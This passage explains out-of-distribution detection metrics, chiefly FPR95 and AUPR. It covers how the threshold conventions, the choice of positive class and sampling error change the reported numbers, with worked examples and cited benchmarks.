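The 95% target is also the basis of one of the most common metrics for comparing scores. The evaluation places the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs that it accepts there. This is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95:

$$\text{FPR95} = \text{FPR}(\tau_{95}), \quad \text{where } \text{TPR}(\tau_{95}) = 0.95.$$

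In the running example, where $\tau_{95}$ is −1.645, this is the 25% found earlier, or more precisely 24.9%. Lower is better, and a perfect score has an FPR95 of 0%. A score unrelated to the input has an FPR95 of 95%, not 50%, so even a value of 60% reflects some ability to tell the two kinds of input apart. (Some papers take OOD as the positive class, which gives a different number under the same name.)

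### Computing it on a test set

On real data, the calculation needs the scores of $n$ ID test inputs and $m$ OOD test inputs:

1. Sort the ID scores from highest to lowest.
2. Compute $0.95\,n$, rounded up, and take the score at that position as $\tau$.
3. Count the OOD scores that are at least $\tau$, and divide by $m$.

With 1,000 ID inputs, $\tau$ is the 950th highest score and the TPR is exactly 95%. With 30 ID inputs, no threshold gives exactly 95%, since accepting 28 gives 93.3% and accepting 29 gives 96.7%. In this case, the steps above result in a TPR of 96.7%.

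Software packages differ in how they handle this. The Python library probly returns the FPR at the first threshold where the TPR reaches the target, as above, and the package detectors likewise considers only thresholds with a TPR of at least 95%. Code from DEEL, a research project on dependable machine learning, takes the first point where the TPR has dropped below the target, which makes the result slightly lower. A third option is to interpolate linearly between the two neighbouring points of the ROC curve to find the FPR at a TPR of exactly 95%.

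Without ties, the choice of convention hardly matters. In the running example with 1,000 ID inputs, accepting one more or one fewer changes the FPR by about 0.15 percentage points. But a threshold can't separate inputs with the same score. Suppose that 94% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs score above some value, and another 3% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs score exactly that value. The first convention accepts all the tied inputs and gives an FPR95 of 30%. DEEL's convention rejects them all and gives 20%. Interpolation gives 23.3%, the average FPR of a detector that accepts each tied input with probability one third.

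Ties like these can come from rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many people use to run large networks, has only 128 distinct values from 0.5 up to 1, so thousands of test images can share a few maximum softmax probabilities. Computing the scores in higher precision removes most of these ties.

### From ODIN to current benchmarks

The metric goes back to the 2017 evaluation of ODIN, where Liang and colleagues reported FPR95 alongside the areas under curves that Hendrycks and Gimpel had used to compare scores. In 2018, DeVries and Taylor listed it among the established metrics for the task in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*.

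ODIN's headline result concerns a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on patches cropped from TinyImageNet photographs. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 34.7%, and ODIN reduced it to 4.3%. These are some of the other results:

| Network and ID data | OOD data | FPR95, maximum softmax probability | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
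| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

Liang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the temperature, which was 1,000 for the main result. At such a high temperature the softmax is almost linear, so the score ranks images by the average gap between the top logit and the others. ID images tend to have larger gaps. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the spread among the lower logits also affects the score. ID images have more of this spread, which lowers their scores.

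The headline result is close to a best case, since Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN for this metric on other images from the same OOD dataset. ODIN barely helped in the last row of the table, where the OOD images were held-out classes of the dataset used for training.

More recent work mostly uses ImageNet as the ID data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 scores on EVA02-L, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters, and reported the lowest FPR95 for each of 15 OOD datasets. Among them were:

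| OOD dataset | Images | Lowest FPR95 of 21 scores |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

These numbers are slightly optimistic because the choice among the 21 scores was made after the test results were known. Some of the older datasets contain images of known classes, which raises the FPR95.

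The last row is the researchers' own dataset, made up of mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set whose true class is none of the 1,000. No combination of network and score that they tried had an FPR95 below 51% on it. The best ones used SigLIP2-g, a network that matches images with text, and compared each image with the names of the known classes and thousands of other names. When the researchers replaced those other names with the true names of the OOD classes, which no real detector would have, the FPR95 fell to 6.0%. So the difficulty for this network is mainly in choosing which names to compare with, and much less in features that fail to separate the images.

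Results also depend heavily on the network. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared scores on the OpenOOD benchmark with ImageNet as ID. On a ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 50.5% for the energy score, 40.9% for their own method, RAS, and 34.0% for SCALE, the best method. SCALE multiplies the features by a factor computed from each image, while RAS replaces each feature value with the average value at the same rank in ID images. On the newer ConvNeXt-B, the energy score had an FPR95 of 93.3%, close to the 95% expected from a random score. SCALE had 76.5% and RAS 45.3%.

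FPR95 has little room left to improve on the easiest benchmarks. *TINS* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.21% on iNaturalist with another network that matches images with text. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 2.5% of the iNaturalist images they checked, so a perfect detector might well have a higher FPR95 than *TINS* reports.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "ImageNet". *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a 100-class subset as ID data and four OOD datasets, only two of which are in OpenOOD's ImageNet test. A method's FPR95 in one setup is little evidence of how it would rank in the other.

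### One point on the ROC curve

FPR95 is a single point on the ROC curve, whereas AUROC depends on the whole curve. If $\text{FPR}_t$ is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR equals $t$, then

$$1 - \text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{FPR}_t \, dt.$$

One minus the AUROC is the average FPR over all TPR targets, and FPR95 is the FPR at the 95% target. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore have very different FPR95 values.

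To see this, take the running example as detector A and construct a detector B. Its ID scores again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but its OOD scores have mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Its AUROC is $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{1.25})$, which is exactly the same as $\Phi(3/\sqrt{5})$, or 91%. The FPRs are nevertheless very different:

| TPR | FPR of detector A | FPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
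| 50% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 90% | 19.5% | 33.1% |
| 95% | 24.9% | 61.4% |
| 99% | 36.8% | 95.1% |

B's OOD scores lie in a narrow band just below typical ID scores. A threshold above the band rejects almost all OOD inputs, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of ID inputs falls inside the band, so A is far better by FPR95. B is still the better choice for a system that can tolerate sending a fifth of its ID inputs to a fallback.

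In general, an AUROC of 91% is compatible with any FPR95 from about 4% to 100%. Even an AUROC just under 95% allows an FPR95 of 100%, if slightly more than 5% of ID inputs score below every OOD input and the rest score above them all. Higher AUROCs limit FPR95. For example, an AUROC of 99% implies an FPR95 of at most 20%, because the FPR is at least as high as FPR95 at every TPR from 95% to 100%.

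Real detectors show the same pattern in a milder form. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests with CIFAR-10 as ID, the energy score and RAS had nearly equal AUROCs (90.0% and 90.2%) but FPR95s of 48.2% and 40.2%. The two metrics can also rank methods differently. On a vision transformer with ImageNet as ID, capping unusually high feature values (ReAct) gave an AUROC of 79.1% and an FPR95 of 66.2%. Removing the weights that contribute least to the logits (DICE) gave a worse AUROC, 75.5%, but a slightly better FPR95, 65.2%.

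### The threshold inside the metric

Nobody has to choose a value of $\tau$ to compute FPR95, because the ID scores determine it. Rescaling the scores, for instance by taking their logarithms, moves the threshold along with them and leaves FPR95 unchanged. People sometimes describe FPR95 as independent of the threshold, which is accurate in these two respects. Liang and colleagues suggest this description when they define FPR95 and then introduce AUROC as "also a threshold-independent metric".

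But the metric evaluates the detector at one threshold, and a different target true positive rate would give a different number. With a target of 80% instead of 95%, detector B would have a lower false positive rate than A. DeVries and Taylor warn that a detector's quality can vary widely even with small changes in the threshold.

The standard calculation of FPR95 takes the threshold from the test ID scores, so the TPR on the test set is 95% by construction. A deployed detector's threshold has to be chosen beforehand on validation data, so its TPR on new inputs will be slightly off from 95%, and its FPR can differ from FPR95. With 1,000 validation inputs in the running example, the FPR at the chosen threshold would usually be between 23% and 27%.

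The gap becomes large when the ID data change. In the earlier case where blur lowers every ID score by one standard deviation, the deployed detector rejects 26% of ID inputs, and it still accepts 24.9% of OOD inputs if their scores stay the same. FPR95 computed on the blurred data is 43%, because the calculation lowers the threshold to −2.645 to bring the TPR back to 95%. This figure fairly summarizes how well the score still separates ID from OOD inputs, but it is not either error rate of the deployed detector. To find those, an operator should measure the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use.

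### When is a gain just noise?

An FPR95 estimated from a finite test set has two sources of sampling error. The threshold varies with the ID sample, and the share of OOD examples above a given threshold varies with the OOD sample.

At a fixed threshold, the number of accepted OOD inputs out of $m$ follows a binomial distribution, so the accepted share has variance $F(1-F)/m$, where $F$ is the true FPR95.

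For the second part, start with the error in the TPR. A threshold from $n$ ID inputs has a true TPR that varies around 95% with a variance of about $0.05 \times 0.95/n$, as with the validation sets earlier. An error in the TPR then carries over to the FPR. If the threshold drops by a small amount $d$, the TPR rises by $p_{\text{ID}}(\tau)\,d$ and the FPR by $p_{\text{OOD}}(\tau)\,d$, where $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ are the densities of the score. Each point of TPR therefore costs $r$ points of FPR, with

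$$r = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{ID}}(\tau)}.$$

The two samples are independent, so the variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{FPR95}) \approx r^2\,\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n} + \frac{F(1-F)}{m}.$$

In the running example, $r$ is 1.54 and $F$ is 0.249. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the ID part contributes 1.1 percentage points and the OOD part 1.4, which combine to a standard error of about 1.7 points. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is 0.55 points.

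Harder OOD data can make the ID part of the error larger than the OOD part. If the OOD scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, $r$ is 3.1, because the threshold lies where OOD scores are dense and ID scores are sparse. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the ID part is then 2.2 points, the OOD part 1.4 points and the total 2.6 points. Collecting more OOD images would reduce the total only slightly.

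Rozumnyi and colleagues give only the OOD part, with the threshold held fixed. This is reasonable because they have 48,365 ID images, so the ID part would be only 0.3 points even with $r = 3$. They point out that the OOD part can't exceed $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is 1.95 points for their 655 OOD images. As a check, they drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each dataset they compared. The FPR95 had a standard deviation between 1.4 and 1.8 points across subsets.

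That is easily precise enough to show that their dataset is harder than the others, since it is 16.8 points above the next hardest, but not to rank the best networks on it. Across the 21 scores, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4% for DINOv3-7B and 65.0% for EVA02-L, a difference of four images.

If two detectors run on the same test images, their errors partly cancel, and the comparison can be more precise than the separate standard errors suggest. Let $b$ be the number of OOD images that only the first detector accepts and $c$ the number that only the second accepts. With the thresholds held fixed, the difference in FPR95 is $(b-c)/m$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/m$ when the difference is small. For 10,000 OOD images and a gain of half a point:

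| Accepted only by the first detector | Accepted only by the second detector | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 0.5 points | 0.16 points |
| 1,050 | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.45 points |

The gain in the first row is probably real, but the gain in the second could easily be chance. Papers rarely report $b$ and $c$. Anyone with the scores can also resample both test sets with replacement, recompute both FPR95s each time, and look at the spread of the difference. This spread includes the error in the thresholds too.

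This all assumes the images are independent draws, which is often too optimistic. NINCO's 5,879 images come from only 64 classes, and a detector that accepts one picture of a species will tend to accept others of the same species. For an FPR95 of 16.9%, the formula for independent draws gives a standard error of 0.5 points. If acceptances within a class had a correlation of 0.1 (a made-up value, but not an extreme one), the standard error would be about 1.6 points when generalizing to new classes of the same kind. Retraining the network from a different random start adds more variation, which is why DeVries and Taylor average their results over five runs.

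A gain can also be too large to come from sampling error and still not mean much. In Guglielmo and Masana's results for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SCALE has an average false positive rate of 34.0%, compared with 35.1% for a related method, ASH-S. The OOD datasets behind these averages have roughly 5,000 to 50,000 images each, so the sampling error is probably a few tenths of a point. But with a smaller network on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, ASH-S does better, at 38.2% compared with 38.9% for SCALE. I would not choose between the two methods on a difference of this size, especially since both had settings tuned on OOD data.

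### Detection error

Liang and colleagues also reported a detection error, the average of the two error rates at a TPR of 95%:

$$P_e = 0.5\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR} = 0.025 + 0.5 \times \text{FPR95}.$$

Detection error adds no information because it can be computed from FPR95. The headline reduction in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% corresponds to a reduction in detection error from 19.9% to 4.7%. Even a perfect scoring function has a detection error of 2.5%, since the threshold still rejects 5% of the ID inputs.

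DeVries and Taylor use the same name for a different quantity, the smallest average error at any threshold:

$$\min_\tau \big[\,0.5\,(1 - \text{TPR}(\tau)) + 0.5\,\text{FPR}(\tau)\,\big].$$

This version is 0% for a perfect detector and never exceeds 50%, because accepting every input gives an error of 50%. It can be far lower than the error at a fixed TPR. For detector A, the minimum error is 14.6%, at a threshold of −1.42, compared with 15.0% at a TPR of 95%. For detector B, the minimum is also 14.6%, but the error at a TPR of 95% is 33.2%. A reader who compares a minimum from one paper with a fixed-TPR value from another could conclude that one detector is twice as good as the other, even if both papers tested the same detector.

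Finding the threshold that gives the minimum also requires the OOD test scores, so the minimum is more of a best case than FPR95, whose threshold depends only on ID scores.

Both versions weight the two error rates equally, so they equal the actual fraction of mistakes only if half of all inputs are OOD, whereas FPR95 assumes nothing about the OOD share. If 1% of inputs are OOD, detector A at its 95% threshold makes mistakes on 5.2% of inputs, nearly all of them rejected ID inputs. At this OOD share, a threshold of about −3.26 minimizes mistakes. It reduces them to 0.6% of inputs but accepts 55% of the OOD inputs.

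## Which class is called positive, and how it changes the numbers

So far, FPR95 has meant the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. This takes ID as the positive class. Many papers take OOD as positive because they treat the detector as an alarm for OOD inputs. A true positive is then an OOD input that the detector rejects, and a false positive is an ID input that it rejects. Under this convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD inputs.

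### One detector, two values

The two definitions lead to different thresholds on the same scores. In the running example, 95% of ID scores lie above −1.645, and 95% of OOD scores lie below $-3 + 2 \times 1.645 = 0.29$. This gives:

| Positive class | Threshold | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −1.645 | 95% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| OOD | 0.29 | 38.6% | 5% | 61.4% |

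Both values are correct, and a paper could print either one in a column headed "FPR95".

The choice of positive class can also reverse a ranking. With ID as the positive class, detector A, the running example, has an FPR95 of 24.9%, and detector B, from the comparison of ROC curves, has an FPR95 of 61.4%. With OOD as the positive class, the two values swap, and B is far better. This happens because B is A with the two kinds of input exchanged. Reversing the sign of A's scores, subtracting 3 and halving the result turns A's OOD scores into B's ID scores, and A's ID scores into B's OOD scores.

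Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found the same kind of reversal among nine detectors whose scores they simulated. Two of the detectors had the same AUROC, 84.7%. With OOD as the positive class, their FPR95s were 60.8% and 46.3%, so the second looks better. The paper also gives FNR95, which is apparently the share of OOD inputs missed when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. The FNR95s were 46.5% and 80.1%, so on this metric the first looks better. The researchers warn that reporting only one of two such metrics can mislead.

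### Why AUROC stays the same

AUROC doesn't depend on the positive class, as long as the score changes direction along with it. With OOD as positive, a high score should mean "likely OOD", so $-S$ takes the place of $S$. The AUROC is then the probability that a random OOD input has the higher value of $-S$:

$$P(-S_{\text{OOD}} > -S_{\text{ID}}) = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}}).$$

The right side is the ID-positive AUROC. Ties count half on both sides.

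The ROC curve itself does change. Suppose that a threshold gives the point $(x, y)$ when ID is positive, so the detector accepts a share $x$ of OOD inputs and a share $y$ of ID inputs. With OOD as positive, the TPR is the share of OOD inputs rejected, $1-x$, and the FPR is the share of ID inputs rejected, $1-y$. The point therefore moves to $(1-y,\, 1-x)$, its reflection in the line from the top left corner of the plot to the bottom right. This reflection maps the region under the old curve onto the region under the new one, and reflections preserve area, so the area under the curve stays the same.

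FPR95 changes because it depends on a single point on the curve, and swapping the positive class changes which point is used. With ID as the positive class, FPR95 is the horizontal position where the original curve reaches a height of 95%. With OOD as the positive class, it is the distance from the original curve to the top of the plot at a horizontal position of 5%.

In the running example, swapping the labels without reversing the score gives an AUROC of 9% instead of 91%, which is easy to spot. But a reader who expects one convention can't tell from a false positive rate of 61.4% that the other was used.

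### When the two values agree

The two values are equal if the ROC curve is its own mirror image, as it is for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. For the harder kind of OOD input used earlier, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, FPR95 is 74% under both conventions.

More generally, let the ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD scores mean $-d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

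$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID-positive}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645 - d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD-positive}} = \Phi(1.645\,\sigma - d).$$

Setting the two arguments equal and rearranging gives

$$(1-\sigma)\,\big(1.645\,(1+\sigma) - d\big) = 0.$$

So the values agree only if $\sigma = 1$ or $d = 1.645\,(1+\sigma)$. In the second case, a single threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and rejects 95% of OOD inputs, so both values are 5%.

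The 5% mark matters for other distributions too. If the ID-positive FPR95 is below 5%, some threshold accepts at least 95% of ID inputs and rejects more than 95% of OOD inputs, so the OOD-positive FPR95 is at most 5%. The same argument holds with the classes swapped. The 0.21% that *TINS* reports on iNaturalist would therefore be excellent whichever class is positive.

When FPR95 under one convention is above 5%, it reveals very little about FPR95 under the other. For example, if a detector has an ID-positive FPR95 of 24.9% and an AUROC of 91%, its OOD-positive FPR95 could be anything from just over 5% to 100%, depending on the shape of its ROC curve. No formula can therefore make FPR95 values comparable between papers that used different conventions.

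When a detector is compared with a model that has only one TPR and one FPR, swapping the positive class can change the size of the detector's advantage but can't turn it into a disadvantage. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared its detector with language models that gave only a yes-or-no verdict on each input, measuring the detector's FPR at the language model's TPR. On one test with Cora, a citation network, the detector's FPR was 25.3% and GPT-4o mini's was 34.9%. Swapping the classes means comparing TPRs at the same FPR instead. Since a ROC curve never falls, a detector with a lower FPR at the same TPR also has at least as high a TPR at the same FPR.

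### The split in the literature

The two conventions have coexisted for years. The ODIN paper takes ID as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list four works that do so (including the ODIN paper and Hendrycks and Gimpel's), three that take OOD as positive, and one that doesn't say. They conclude that two papers in their list report different metrics under the name FPR95.

A change of positive class is easiest to miss between two versions of the same benchmark. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states that ID is the positive class for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), and its explanation of AUROC also treats ID as positive. Its definition of FPR95 doesn't name a positive class, but presumably follows the same convention.

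In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class. They say so explicitly in their paragraph on metrics, although their formal definition of the task assigns 1 to ID inputs and 0 to OOD inputs, and their formula for a detector does the opposite. They cite machine learning convention and the work of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The second citation is weak support, because Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR with each class as positive in turn and didn't use FPR95.

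As defined in the two texts, FPR95 is a different quantity in each version's tables, even though both versions test networks trained on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The benchmark's code may follow a different convention from the paper that describes it.

The difference also affects how to read later work. Vishwakarma and colleagues described FPR95s of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD as shares of OOD inputs let through, which is right under the 2022 text, but under the v1.5 text the same figures would be shares of ID inputs rejected. Guglielmo and Masana's averages on the OpenOOD benchmark need the same check.

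### Two libraries, two answers

A library's source code shows which class it treats as positive. The Python library detectors labels ID inputs 1 and OOD inputs 0, and requires higher scores for ID inputs. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels OOD inputs 1 and requires higher scores for OOD inputs. Both libraries return the FPR at the first threshold where the TPR reaches 95%. On large samples from the running example, with the sign of the scores adjusted for each library, the detectors library would return about 24.9% and pytorch-ood about 61.4%.

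The pytorch-ood documentation refers readers to the ODIN paper for more about FPR95, but that paper treats the opposite class as positive. Someone who uses the library to reproduce ODIN's results could therefore get very different numbers even if the network and the score are correct. Swapping the labels and negating the scores would fix this.

Both libraries report AUPR with each class as positive, under the names AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. The `detectors` library seems to calculate AUPR-Out incorrectly. It makes OOD the positive class but doesn't reverse the scores, so the inputs that look most familiar rank as the most likely to be OOD. A perfect detector would then get about 31% instead of 100% on a large test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. `pytorch-ood` reverses the scores when it changes the positive class.

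### Definitions in recent papers

Recent papers don't all use the same convention. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. They describe FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD when the TPR is 95%, so OOD is positive. On data from the streaming platform Twitch, their method TIDE has an FPR95 of 46.6%, compared with 81.2% for an earlier method, GNNSafe. By this definition, TIDE rejects nearly half of the ID nodes when it catches 95% of the OOD nodes. Under the ODIN definition, the same figure would mean that TIDE rejects 5% of the ID nodes and misses nearly half of the OOD ones.

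*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 detection methods on medical images, mixes the two conventions in one definition. It takes OOD as the positive class but defines FPR95 as the FPR "when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified". It attributes the choice of OOD as positive to both versions of OpenOOD, although the text of the 2022 version takes ID as positive.

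Taken literally, this definition makes the metric useless, because every method would have an FPR of 5%. With OOD as positive, the FPR is the share of ID inputs the detector rejects, and the definition has it accept 95% of them. The averages in the main results range from 12.0% to 92.8%, so the researchers must have computed something else. It could be either of the usual quantities, depending on whether the definition is wrong about the positive class or about the threshold. Finding out which would require checking the OpenOOD code they built on.

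The choice of positive class affects the precision of the results as well as their meaning, because the benchmark has few ID test images, with only 181 for brain scans. If ID is positive, the threshold depends on roughly the nine lowest-scoring of these scans. If OOD is positive, the threshold comes from the larger OOD sets, but the FPR is a share of only 181 scans. When that share is near 50%, its standard error is 3.7 percentage points even if the threshold is exactly right.

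In the running example, the convention also has a large effect on how precisely FPR95 is estimated. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the standard error is about 1.7 points when ID is positive and about 5.3 points when OOD is positive. Treating OOD as positive reverses the roles of the two samples in the variance formula. At the threshold of 0.29, the ID density is 7.4 times the OOD density, so a small error in the threshold causes a large change in the share of ID inputs rejected. For detector B, however, the OOD-positive value is more precise.

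### Which error should be held at 5%?

The main reason to call OOD inputs positive is that it matches ordinary usage. A medical test is positive when it finds a disease, and a false positive is a false alarm. Under the ID-positive convention, a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector missed, which is confusing to readers from medicine or fraud detection. The OOD-positive FPR95 also measures something that matters for safety, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

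When OOD is the positive class, the threshold for FPR at 95% TPR depends on the OOD test inputs, so a benchmark with five OOD datasets generally uses five different thresholds. When ID is the positive class, the threshold stays the same for every OOD dataset, and a designer can set it before deployment. The ID-positive version therefore seems the better default for comparing detectors that will face unknown kinds of OOD input.

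But a paper can report this quantity without calling ID inputs positive, because the choice of positive class is separate from the choice of which error to hold at 5%. In the running example, a paper could take OOD as positive and report a TPR of 75.1% at an FPR of 5%. The detector catches 75.1% of OOD inputs while rejecting 5% of ID inputs, which is the same result as an ID-positive FPR95 of 24.9%.

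*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, combines the two ideas. High scores indicate an anomaly, as in an alarm system, but one of the detectors sets its alarm threshold using ID data alone, at the highest score on held-out ID steps. If the $n$ held-out steps were drawn independently, the expected false alarm rate on new ID steps would be at most $1/(n+1)$, by the same ranking argument as before. An agent's consecutive steps depend on each other, so this is only a rough guide.

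### What a paper has to state

A paper should at least state which class is positive, but defining FPR at 95% TPR in a full sentence is safer, since *OpenMIBOOD* names the positive class and is still ambiguous. Either "the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs" or "the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector rejects 95% of OOD inputs" would be clear. The definition has to match the code, so the paper should also name the library and version, or publish the function that computes the metric.

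Reporting both values takes almost no extra work once the scores exist, and it would have shown that detectors A and B have opposite strengths. Publishing the scores is even better, because readers can then compute either value themselves.

If it is unclear which class is positive in an older paper, a reader can run a standard baseline, such as the maximum softmax probability, on the same network and data, compute FPR95 with each class as positive, and see which value matches the published one. This works only if the paper's network is available and the two values differ by more than the sampling error. Otherwise, the AUROC is safer to compare.

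## The area under the precision-recall curve

Papers also commonly report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, changes when the positive class is swapped. Precision, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures, is the share of a detector's positive calls that are correct. It matters to anyone who reviews rejected inputs, because it determines how much of their work goes into false alarms.

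### Precision, recall and average precision

For either choice of positive class,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FP}}.$$

Recall is another name for the TPR. When OOD is the positive class, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD. When ID is the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID.

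The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for all thresholds. To build it with OOD as positive, sort the inputs from most to least suspicious and move the threshold so that the detector rejects one more input at a time. Take five inputs in the order OOD, ID, ID, OOD, ID:

| Inputs rejected | Last one rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OOD | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | ID | 1/2 | 1/2 |
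| 3 | ID | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | OOD | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 5 | ID | 2/5 | 2/2 |

Recall never falls on the way down the table, but precision drops with each ID input and recovers at the next OOD input. The usual estimate of the area is average precision, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, gives as

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j.$$

Here $P_j$ and $R_j$ are precision and recall once the detector has rejected all inputs with the $j$ most suspicious distinct scores, and $R_0 = 0$. Only rows where recall increases contribute. In the example, these are rows 1 and 4, so the sum is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. This is AUPR-Out, the area with OOD inputs as the positive class.

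AUPR-In treats the ID inputs as positive and ranks the inputs from most to least familiar: ID, OOD, ID, ID, OOD. Precision at the three ID inputs is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.81. The AUROC is 0.67, since the detector orders four of the six ID-OOD pairs correctly.

### The same ranking with more ID inputs

If each ID input is replaced by ten copies of itself, the detector is no better or worse, and it still orders two thirds of the pairs correctly. But by the time it rejects the second OOD input, it has also rejected 20 ID inputs, so precision at that point falls from 2/4 to 2/22. AUPR-Out falls to 0.55, and AUPR-In rises to 0.97.

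A higher AUPR-In does not necessarily mean better detection, because the chance level may also have risen. If scores are unrelated to the kind of input, precision at every threshold is roughly the share of positives in the test set, and so is the AUPR. With the ten copies, the chance level of AUPR-In is 30/32, or 94%, so an AUPR-In of 97% is only about three points above chance. The chance level of AUPR-Out has dropped from 40% to 6%.

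Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level next to every AUPR, and their tables show how much it matters. One row tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset. Another tests a classifier of film reviews from IMDB, which labels them positive or negative, on product reviews. All scores come from the maximum softmax probability:

| ID data / OOD data | AUROC | AUPR-In (chance) | AUPR-Out (chance) |
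|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SUN | 95% | 89% (33%) | 97% (67%) |
| IMDB / Customer Reviews | 95% | 99% (89%) | 60% (11%) |

The OOD share explains only part of the gap between 97% and 60%. If the scores in both tests had normal distributions with equal spread and an AUROC of 95%, AUPR-Out would be about 97% at an OOD share of 67%, and about 78% at 11%. The remaining 18 points must come from the shape of the curve. Without the chance levels, a reader couldn't separate the two effects.

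An AUPR is hard to interpret unless the paper states the positive class and the share of OOD examples. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) has a table of AUPRs whose caption and column headings give neither. The table's value of 93.2% for the energy score, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, would be very good if the chance level were 50% and poor if it were 90%.

In the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD, OOD images often greatly outnumber ID images, which raises AUPR-Out and lowers AUPR-In. Gutbrod and colleagues combine the two into their harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either value is low. But the mean still depends on the share of OOD inputs. In the five-input example, the copying lowers it from 78% to 70% even though the detector is the same.

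A cleaner solution is to fix the share of OOD examples. Mittag and colleagues pair each score recorded after an anomaly starts with one score from a clean run, so both classes are equally common and random guessing would give an AUPR of 50%. Their average AUPRs range from 53.0% to 85.1%, so the lowest is barely better than guessing. The survey on graphs instead reports average precision separately for each OOD share.

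### How many alarms are real?

The precision of a detector in use follows from its two error rates and the OOD share $\pi$. Let OOD be the positive class. Out of $N$ inputs, $\pi N$ are OOD, and the detector rejects $\pi N \cdot \text{TPR}$ of them. It also rejects $(1-\pi)N \cdot \text{FPR}$ ID inputs. The $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

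In the running example, the threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs catches 75.1% of OOD inputs. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD. The detector catches 75 of the 100 OOD inputs and rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 13% of its alarms are real. Other shares give very different results, although neither the detector nor the threshold changes:

| OOD share | Alarms that are real, at 5% of ID inputs rejected | AUPR-Out |
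|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 93% |
| 10% | 63% | 79% |
| 1% | 13% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 44% |

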